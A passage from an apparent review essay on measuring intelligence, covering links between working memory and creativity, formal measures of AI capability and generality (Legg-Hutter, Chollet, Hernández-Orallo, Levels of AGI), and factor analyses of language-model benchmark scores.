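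If any two insight problems correlate at only 0.15, the total score on four of them would have a reliability of about 0.41, where 1 means no measurement error, and the total score on 40 would have a reliability of about 0.88. An observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If working memory truly correlates at 0.72 with insight problem solving, and the memory test has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.41 with four problems and 0.60 with 40.

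Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero without changing its direction, so unreliable problems can explain why many studies find weak correlations but not why a few find negative ones. However, a small sample can produce a negative correlation by chance when the true one is weakly positive.

Adding more problems to a test of insight won't help if the problems don't measure insight. A person can sometimes solve an "insight" problem by patient analysis and an ordinary one through a sudden realisation. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found that people who reported stronger feelings of insight tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.40 on insight problems and 0.24 on problems that supposedly required no insight. A high correlation between memory and success on insight problems may therefore arise partly because some people solve them by analysis.

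Korovkin and colleagues tried to measure how the demand on memory changes as people solve a problem. In their first experiment, 32 people solved puzzles while pressing keys to classify shapes on a screen. Slower key presses meant the puzzle was using more mental resources. In one of the insight problems, a drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of four to five, and the solver must work out how many to take out to be sure of a matching pair. The ratio is irrelevant, and the answer is three.

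Across their experiments, the demand rose steadily during ordinary problems as people did more calculations. For insight problems, the researchers concluded that people need memory for storage throughout and control of attention mainly just before the solution, though they call this pattern debatable. They excluded solutions that took less than 30 seconds, in case people knew the puzzle, and attempts that lasted more than five minutes. These exclusions removed 50 of the 128 attempts at insight problems in the first experiment, probably including some quick, genuine insights.

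### Producing varied ideas

Creative work, unlike insight problems, usually has no single right answer, so psychologists also test divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. In the most common test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Researchers may score the number, variety or originality of the ideas.

Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people. The average correlation was 0.25, so intelligence accounted for about 6% of the variation in divergent thinking. This is higher than the 0.17 Kyung Hee Kim estimated in 2005, mainly because Gerwig and colleagues corrected for unreliable tests.

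The correlation also depends on what researchers ask people to do. It was about 0.20 when they counted ideas, but reached 0.37 when they told people to be creative and scored originality. When they presented the test as a relaxed game, they found no significant correlation. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) report in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that some studies using a broad range of tests, which further reduces measurement error, have found correlations between 0.40 and 0.51.

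Working memory is less closely related to divergent thinking. Gerver, Griffin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15 in *Memory and creativity* (2023). The correlation was 0.23 for problems with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" ("ice"). People's ability to search their long-term memory, for example by naming as many animals as possible, predicted creative thinking better than working memory did.

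Gong, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *A Positive Association between Working Memory Capacity and Human Creativity*, found an even lower correlation of 0.083 across 28 papers. Their separate estimates for three types of memory task were all higher, between 0.12 and 0.16. An average lower than all of its parts is hard to interpret, so Gerver and colleagues' estimate is probably more reliable.

Chuderski and Jastrzębski's correlation of 0.72 is much higher than any of these figures, partly because using so many tests reduced measurement error. But measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the tests of memory and divergent thinking each had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for that error would raise a correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.19. Working memory seems to matter more for solving puzzles with a right answer than for thinking of unusual uses for a brick.

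### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps people to be creative only up to a point, usually an IQ of about 120. Weiss and colleagues trace the hypothesis to a misreading of the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for strong divergent thinking but did not guarantee it. If Guilford was right, a graph of creativity against IQ would look like a triangle, with uniformly low creativity scores at low IQs and a wide range of scores at high IQs. Average creativity could still rise steadily with IQ across the whole range, as Guilford found.

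Even a triangular scatterplot, with no highly creative people at low IQs, is weak evidence that creativity requires intelligence. Suppose the two correlate at 0.25 and creativity requires no minimum IQ. About 1% of people with an IQ of 85 would be at least two standard deviations above average in creativity, compared with 3.5% of people with an IQ of 115. The percentage would be even smaller at lower IQs, which are also rarer. A modest sample could easily include no highly creative people with low IQs.

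The usual test of the threshold hypothesis is to split people at an IQ of 120 and compare the correlation between intelligence and creativity in the two groups. This is misleading because the narrow range of IQs above 120 lowers the correlation there. If the correlation across the whole population is 0.25 and the relation is a straight line, it will be about 0.21 below 120 and 0.10 above it. A sample of 300 would include only about 27 people above 120, too few to distinguish 0.10 from zero. A researcher could therefore find a "threshold" even if creativity rises, on average, by the same amount with each IQ point at every level.

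Studies with better methods have found little evidence of a threshold at an IQ of 120. Weiss and colleagues used three methods that did not split people into groups, in samples of 456 and 438 people, and none of them showed a threshold. Kim's 2005 review found that IQ and creativity scores had a correlation of 0.24 below 120 and 0.20 above it, a difference that chance could explain.

Other studies have found thresholds at different IQs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, studied 568 Chinese children and put the threshold at 109 for the number and variety of ideas and at 117 for originality. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues put it at 85, 100 or 120, depending on how they scored creativity. If intelligence stopped mattering above a certain level, that level should not vary this much with the scoring.

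Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, analysed a much larger sample of 9,358 students in Hong Kong and found no change in the relationship at an IQ of 120. In the best-fitting model, the slope changed at about 102. Ten more IQ points went with about one more use for an object below that score, and about 0.3 more above it. But this model fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the students belonged to an enrichment programme where the average IQ was about 120, so probably only about a tenth of them scored below 102. The study also counted ideas without judging their originality. At most, it suggests that the benefit of intelligence shrinks at higher IQs without disappearing.

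### Creative achievement

Thinking of uses for a brick is very different from writing a good novel or making a scientific discovery. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) combined 30 studies of creative accomplishments, such as publications, inventions and awards, and found an average correlation with intelligence of 0.16. The correlation was higher for achievements in science than for the arts or everyday creativity.

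Childhood intelligence tests predicted even less in one long-term study that Karwowski and colleagues describe. Among 1,594 people, reasoning test scores at about age 11 to 13 correlated at only 0.05 with creative achievement at age 52.

These figures can be low even if intelligence matters. A test takes minutes, but a notable achievement may take decades and also depends on motivation, opportunity and luck. Most people have no major creative achievements, so their scores bunch together at the bottom of the scale. People who enter a demanding field have often already done well at school, which narrows the range of ability within it. Nearly all the mathematically precocious children in Park, Lubinski and Benbow's study would have had IQs well above 120, yet the more able ones were still more likely to produce notable creative work. Jauk and colleagues also found no threshold for creative achievement,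 although they found several for divergent thinking.

The low correlations also cast doubt on insight problems as a measure of originality. Gerver and colleagues cite a study by Roger Beaty and others in which success on these problems was almost uncorrelated with creative achievement, while divergent thinking has predicted it moderately well or better. So insight problems, the test of originality most closely tied to working memory, may be one of the least relevant to original work. Someone already knows the answers, and the solver doesn't have to choose the problem or judge whether an idea is worth years of effort.

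These studies show fairly clearly that capacity and originality correlate in the general population, but the correlation is usually weak, except on insight problems. Karwowski and colleagues' meta-analysis did not cover the rare people whose work changed a whole field, so we can't tell from it whether the same is true among them.

Whether greater capacity makes people more original is much less certain. Gong and colleagues cite one study in which 13 weeks of memory training improved several measures of creativity, but similar training has usually failed to improve reasoning. Research on alcohol and brain damage shows that people can sometimes do better on insight problems when they have less control of their attention, but not that they would produce better original work over months or years.

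## Measuring capability and generality separately

Correlations describe a population, so AI researchers need other measures to judge a single system. Their best-known proposals produce a single score, which again makes it hard to tell breadth from peak capability. Hernández-Orallo's team uses two numbers, one for capability, meaning how difficult a task the system can solve, and one for generality, meaning how consistently it solves tasks up to that difficulty.

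### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game of chess or a slot machine. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1, and add up the agent's results:

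Υ = Σ *V*ᵢ × 2^(−*K*ᵢ)

Here *V*ᵢ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *i*, and *K*ᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

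The measure rewards coverage far more than peak capability. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue would excel at chess, but chess has a small weight, and it would fail almost everywhere else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in the rest.

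Legg and Hutter acknowledge that complexity is different from difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy, while Go has short rules but is very hard to play well. The measure therefore gives some very hard problems a large weight and some trivial ones almost none.

No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can always find the shortest program for a given job. A tester could approximate it with a sample of environments, but would first have to choose a reference machine, the computer on which to measure program length. The choice matters because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes each length by at most a constant, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by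 a factor of about a million.

Suppose agent X has an expected reward of 0.9 in environment M and 0.1 in environment N, while agent Y has the reverse. If M takes 10 bits to describe and N takes 13, M has eight times the weight of N. X's score from the two environments is then about 4.3 times Y's, since (8 × 0.9 + 0.1) / (8 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3. On a machine that describes N in 10 bits and M in 13, Y's score is about 4.3 times X's.

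Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. They imagined an environment in which the right first action brings full reward forever and any other brings none. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action will then score above 0.999, and all others will score below 0.001, whatever else they can do. The machine need not be very unusual, since making every other environment's program about ten bits longer is enough to cut its weight to about a thousandth.

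They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can get as close to the maximum score as you like with the right choice of reference machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which is notable because Hutter helped invent it.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Averaging ordinary test scores raises a similar problem because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes, there is no canonical distribution of tasks to average over.

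### Skill relative to priors and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

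value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

A task's value is how much the tester cares about it. Priors are the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is missing from both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that works in training.

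Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails when −0.1 turns out to be "true". A learner that stored both examples and gave each new point the label of the nearest one would have classified −0.1 correctly. Storing the examples seemed wasteful during training and helped only with the new point.

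Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its score on Chollet's measure is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A test of skill alone would rate them equal, but Chollet's measure rates the first as twice as intelligent. A program that could already do the task before training would get a low score, however well it performed.

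Chollet's measure is useful for comparing learners, but it gives little information about what a finished system can do. An inefficient learner trained on enormous amounts of data may have both wide coverage and high peaks. The measure is no more objective than Legg and Hutter's, since it also uses shortest programs and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet acknowledges this, and to measure human-like intelligence he would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people. Because the score is an average over tasks, a system that learns every task fairly efficiently could score the same as one that learns half of them very efficiently and the rest inefficiently.

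### From a curve to two numbers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from a curve, ψ(*h*), which gives the share of problems of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to a difficulty of 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, capability doesn't rise when a tester adds easy questions.

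Generality depends on where the area lies. If an agent solves everything up to its limit, its curve is a step with a height of 1 and a width of Ψ, so the average difficulty of the problems it solves is Ψ/2. An agent that has the same capability but fails some of those problems must make up the area with harder ones, which raises the average. The researchers turn this into a measure as follows:

- *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* adds up the agent's successes, each multiplied by its difficulty.
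- *M*/Ψ is the average difficulty of the problems the agent solves.
- 2*M*/Ψ − Ψ is zero for a perfect step and positive for any other curve.
- Multiplying this by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread, *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), which has the same units as difficulty.
- Generality is 1/*S*.

The table applies the formulas to three imaginary agents, with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Problems solved | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
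|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to 5, none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |
| C | All up to 2, half beyond | 2 + 4 = 6 | 26 | √(52 − 36) = 4 | 0.25 |

A and B are equally capable, but A is far more general. C is more capable than A and less general.

C also shows that capability can rise while generality stays the same. An agent that solves half of the problems at each difficulty up to 8 has a capability of 4 and a spread of 4. If its curve shifts two units toward higher difficulty, and it solves every problem below difficulty 2, the agent becomes C, with a capability of 6 and a spread that is still 4.

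A fully general agent is predictable because, if it solves one problem, it will also solve every easier one. When two agents are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so which one can do more no longer depends on the list of tasks.

To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, the researchers also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1. Agent A scores 1, and agent B scores 0, as does any agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty. An agent that failed every task up to difficulty 5 and solved every harder one would score −1.

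A system can be general in this sense without handling many kinds of task. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe a pocket calculator as general at multiplication, even though it fails when the numbers have too many digits. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general. But the ordinary calculator is general only because the test contains nothing but multiplication. Suppose it solves every problem up to a difficulty of 5, and the tester then replaces half of the problems at each difficulty with spelling questions. Its capability falls from 5 to 2.5, and its spread rises from 0 to 2.5.

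The curve also doesn't distinguish unreliability from specialisation. B might have a 50% chance of solving each problem, or might always get algebra right and geometry wrong. To find out, a tester would have to repeat problems or look at different abilities separately, as an index of jaggedness does.

### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to existing and new test results. In the four cases below, they calculated difficulty from the problems themselves. The last column is the correlation between capability and normalised generality, which would be negative if more capable agents were less consistent.

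| Test | Who took it | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the maze test, people had to find the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. About 13% of them had negative generality, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes. They may have used strategies that happened to suit harder mazes, but each person attempted only 23 mazes, so some of the negative scores are probably due to chance. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so a factor analyst would have concluded that the test had no strong general factor. Yet some individuals were very general, which a measure of the population could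 not have shown.

In the letter-series test, people and programs had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a gap. The researchers measured each series' difficulty by the length and running time of a computer program that could generate it. Although this measure comes from computing, it predicted people's failures fairly well, with a mean generality of 0.45 among the 48 people.

Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human range on both measures. A program that always answered "a" came out as more general than the other programs of this kind, because "a" happened to be the answer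 to a few easy problems.

For object recognition, the researchers re-analysed an experiment in which people, monkeys and neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest images, people and monkeys always scored above 0.6, which none of the networks managed. The correlation of 0.92 is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from only eight groups and the researchers warn that the design may have produced it. The range of difficulties was narrow, so an agent that solved nearly everything had little room for spread.

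The rats had to pick out a new odour from those they had smelled before, with up to 72 odours in all. Experimenters usually score this test by counting correct choices until the first mistake, as though a rat remembers perfectly until its memory is full. But the rats' chance of success depended only slightly on how many odours they had to remember, which casts doubt on the idea that the test measures a fixed memory capacity.

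The paper reports 13 such analyses, on subjects including chess programs, video games and orangutans. Only three of the correlations between capability and generality were negative, and two of those were weak. The researchers conclude that more capable agents are not generally less consistent.

This is not strong evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which concerns correlations between tests across people. Suppose every able person can solve all problems up to some level of difficulty, and that level is nearly the same for all of them. Each of them is very general, but their scores hardly vary, so the tests will correlate only weakly and the group's general factor will be weak.

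### Who decides what is difficult

Both measures depend on a scale of difficulty. A fair measure of generality requires the scale to put problems in the right order, and a fair measure of capability also requires the right distances between them. Reversing the order, so that the hardest problems count as the easiest, makes A an agent that solves only the hard half. Its capability is still 5, but its spread rises from 0 to 7.1, the highest possible. Keeping the order but stretching the upper end of the scale, by replacing *h* with *h*²/10, leaves A's spread at 0 but lowers its capability to 2.5. B's capability remains 5, so B now looks twice as capable as A.

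For machines, even how to order tasks by difficulty is open to dispute, since long multiplication is hard for people and easy for a calculator. A machine with its own consistent order will seem erratic on a human scale, as people would on the machine's.

The choice of difficulty measure also affected the paper's results. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify irises into three species from the size of their petals and sepals. When they measured a flower's difficulty by whether the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they used the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation was 0.11 for the same programs and flowers.

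It is often easier to measure a problem's difficulty by counting how many test-takers fail it. But then a system's generality depends on which other systems took part, as it did in Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's earlier version of the measure. A developer could enter many copies of one odd specialist and make the other systems look specialised. For the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, Hernández-Orallo's team used each opponent's final score as its difficulty. The winner, Zappa, beat every opponent except the program that came last, which lost all its other games. By this measure, Zappa failed to win only against the easiest opponent, but a different set of entrants could have changed which opponent was easiest.

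The researchers prefer to base difficulty on the resources a problem requires, such as memory or computation, and hope for a universal measure. This approach works reasonably well for letter series, but putting a letter series, a legal argument and a joke on the same scale would be much harder.

### Generality alone

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation needs generality but not intelligence. They say testers usually assume three things: that a system should do many kinds of task, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that success reflects a real underlying ability. They keep only the first. As evidence against the other two, they show that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. This evidence is weak, because people may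 prefer an answer for its style.

A tester can measure how much a system does without assuming that one ability lies behind it, just as *g* can be a useful statistic without being a cause. Dhar and colleagues also make a good case against relying on averages. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only trivial problems and the other only the hardest, and they will behave very differently when the mix of problems changes.

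However, they define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as average performance across tasks, which is the kind of measure they go on to criticise. Later they define it as one over spread and credit the idea to Hernández-Orallo's team, but their formula for spread is different:

*S*² = ∫(*h* − *h̄*)²ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the problems the system solves, so the formula measures how far its successes scatter around that average. A perfect step no longer has a spread of zero. A's spread is 3.2, B's is 6.5 and C's is 7.4. C now counts as less general than B, although it does as well as B on hard problems and better on easy ones. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing else has a spread of 0.8, which makes it about four times as general as A, so A would count as more general if it failed its harder problems.

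Even with the 2021 formula, generality alone isn't enough to choose between agents. The agent that stops at 2 and the agent that stops at 5 both have a spread of zero, so someone choosing between them would have to look at capability.

### "Levels of AGI"

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler way to keep breadth and peak capability apart. Their "Levels of AGI" framework, named after artificial general intelligence, is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". This is coverage, not consistency up to a level of difficulty. Performance is how well the system does on a task compared with people:

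| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, gives DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". They put the general systems of about 2024 only at the "Emerging" level on the framework's criteria,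 though models have improved a great deal since then.

The grid easily distinguishes AlphaGo, which had a very high peak and almost no coverage, from a 2024 chatbot, which had wide coverage and a low peak. But it has no place for a system that falls between narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "broad" column between the two, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality.

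The thresholds are also vague. A general system has to reach its level on "most" tasks, and its rating can depend on how "most" is defined. Suppose one system reaches the 50th percentile on 95 tasks out of 100 and the 99th percentile on 60. Another reaches the 50th percentile on 70 tasks and the 99th on 69. If "most" means more than half, both are virtuosos. If it means at least 80%, the first is competent and the second is emerging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for making generality explicit, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and that any revision is at the developer's discretion.

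Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the framework as a first step. It says existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, which makes it hard to place a system on the grid.

With enough data, a tester could turn the grid into a curve like Hernández-Orallo's by plotting the share of tasks on which a system reaches the 50th percentile, the 90th and so on. But this curve could never rise as the percentile increases, because a system that reaches the 99th percentile on a task has also reached the 50th. The curve would not show that a system fails some of a task's easiest problems if it solves the hardest ones and still has a high overall percentile.

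## The general factor in language models

Hernández-Orallo's measures describe one system at a time. Most researchers who look for general intelligence in language models instead use factor analysis to compare many models. They usually find a general factor, often a stronger one than psychologists find in people. It is harder to say what the factor means, because models differ from one another in ways that people don't.

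### Stronger than in people

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so the researchers kept only 591. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

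The gap between models and people is partly due to measurement. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less random error. The average correlation on the shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since all used text, several were parts of MMLU, and none covered spatial ability, memory or speed. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler batteries correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so test length and similarity together may explain most of the difference.

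Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. They found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. The tests they chose to represent fluid reasoning did not form a separate factor.

Ilić and Gignac named their general factor "artificial general ability" because they doubted that it was intelligence. In Gignac's view, an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, including textbooks and probably questions much like those in the tests, so a high score may be closer to what psychologists call achievement, like a good exam result after years of study. They thought the evidence for achievement might be stronger, but left the question open. Their data could hardly settle it, since none of the 12 tests measured fluid reasoning well.

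Later studies have found factors at least as strong in newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many* (2026) puts the first component at 79% in a recent set of leading models. But a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others, cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog, from a project that rates test questions by the abilities they demand, takes such conflicting results as a sign that the models and tests studied are not varied enough to reveal the structure of a model's abilities.

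### Krakauer's decline

Krakauer's table, with its 39 models and 14 benchmarks, is much smaller but covers a longer period. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period without GPQA, which many of the models had not taken:

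| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his interpretation, the factor was strongest while every developer improved its models in the same way, with larger networks and more data. It weakened when developers began to specialise, and especially when they introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating "depth of search", on which reasoning models excel, from "breadth of recall". This distinction would be close to the one between solving harder problems and covering more subjects.

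The last period contains only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. The observed 64% is therefore compatible with a somewhat weaker general factor, a second factor, or almost no structure. Krakauer calls the second factor only suggestive, and he never found one where he had enough models to test for it.

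His better evidence comes from the two middle periods, with seven models in each and all five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He attributes this to real divergence between models, because release date should make little difference among models released within a few months of each other. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. Models released over a longer period differ more in overall quality, which raises all the correlations. The leading models were also nearing the ceiling on some of these benchmarks by 2024, which would lower the correlations. The factor may have weakened, but the decline could also come from the choice of periods and tests.

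Krakauer also removed the first component from all 19 models' scores and correlated what remained. Competition mathematics and GPQA still correlated positively (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), but seven of the ten correlations were negative. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the negative correlations don't show this. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. This constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25 among five benchmarks, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

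### Release date, size and shared training

A general factor across models may reflect little more than progress over time. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each of two benchmarks that otherwise have nothing in common, they will correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher between benchmarks that span many years.

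Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The average correlation dropped from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it. The correction is incomplete because a developer may release a large model and a small one in the same month, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

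Kearns (2026) examined the effect of model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, following a series of swaps and naming the shape a piece of code would draw. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size accounted for about 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

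Kearns argues that the dominant factor disappears once the statistical model takes account of the language models' size. In his preferred version, two large factors account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But that version also replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves. When he used the curves and left size out, the two factors still accounted for 41% and 37%, so the curves, rather than size, seem to have split the dominant factor.

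It is debatable whether size is a confound. If larger networks are better at everything because they learn better, size is one cause of general ability, and controlling for it removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Size is a bigger problem for a researcher asking whether reasoning and knowledge go together for reasons other than size, because both could depend on size and be otherwise unrelated.

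Models also learn from much the same text, which Krakauer lists as another possible source of positive correlations. Shared text produces a general factor only if some models learn more from it than others, because if they all learned the same things, their scores wouldn't differ. Common training data is a more serious problem for the sample. Hundreds of models on a public leaderboard may be modified versions of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their models for this reason and got similar results with looser exclusion rules.

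The last confound is that developers train their models for the tests. A school could produce a strong general factor by coaching some pupils in every exam subject and others in none. Similarly, well-funded developers can collect training material for mathematics, programming, science and everything else that buyers look at. Scores in these subjects would then correlate across models because some developers had made this effort and others hadn't, even if training in one subject didn't improve scores in another.

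### Tests from the psychology laboratory

One way to reduce the effect of this coaching is to use tasks that developers have little reason to practise. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions:

- In matrix puzzles, the model has to work out the rules behind a three-by-three grid and fill in the missing cell.
- In a spatial task, it searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid opening a box that it already knows to be empty.
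- In a card-sorting task, it has to discover a sorting rule from feedback, and then notice when the rule changes without warning.

They gave these tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer current. A model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. The tests therefore mostly measured the same general factor as the benchmarks, even though few developers would have trained for them.

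The exception was the matrix puzzles presented as images. Scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues see this as evidence of a separate ability to reason about abstract images. But the samples are very small. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the 0.87 comes from only six models. The models may also have had trouble perceiving the images rather than reasoning about them. On the spatial task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 (out of 1) when the image came with a text description that added no new information.

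In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a weaker factor with a larger battery. They gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating digits, naming a colour while ignoring a distracting word, and working out what a character in a story believes. The first component accounted for 39% of the variance, about as much as *g* does in people, and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When they removed the effect of size, it accounted for 27%.

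The weaker factor may mean that coaching has inflated the correlations between ordinary benchmarks. It could also mean that these tasks are more varied or suit language models badly. In one task, the models were supposed to bet on their own answers, and more than two-thirds of them always made the same bet.

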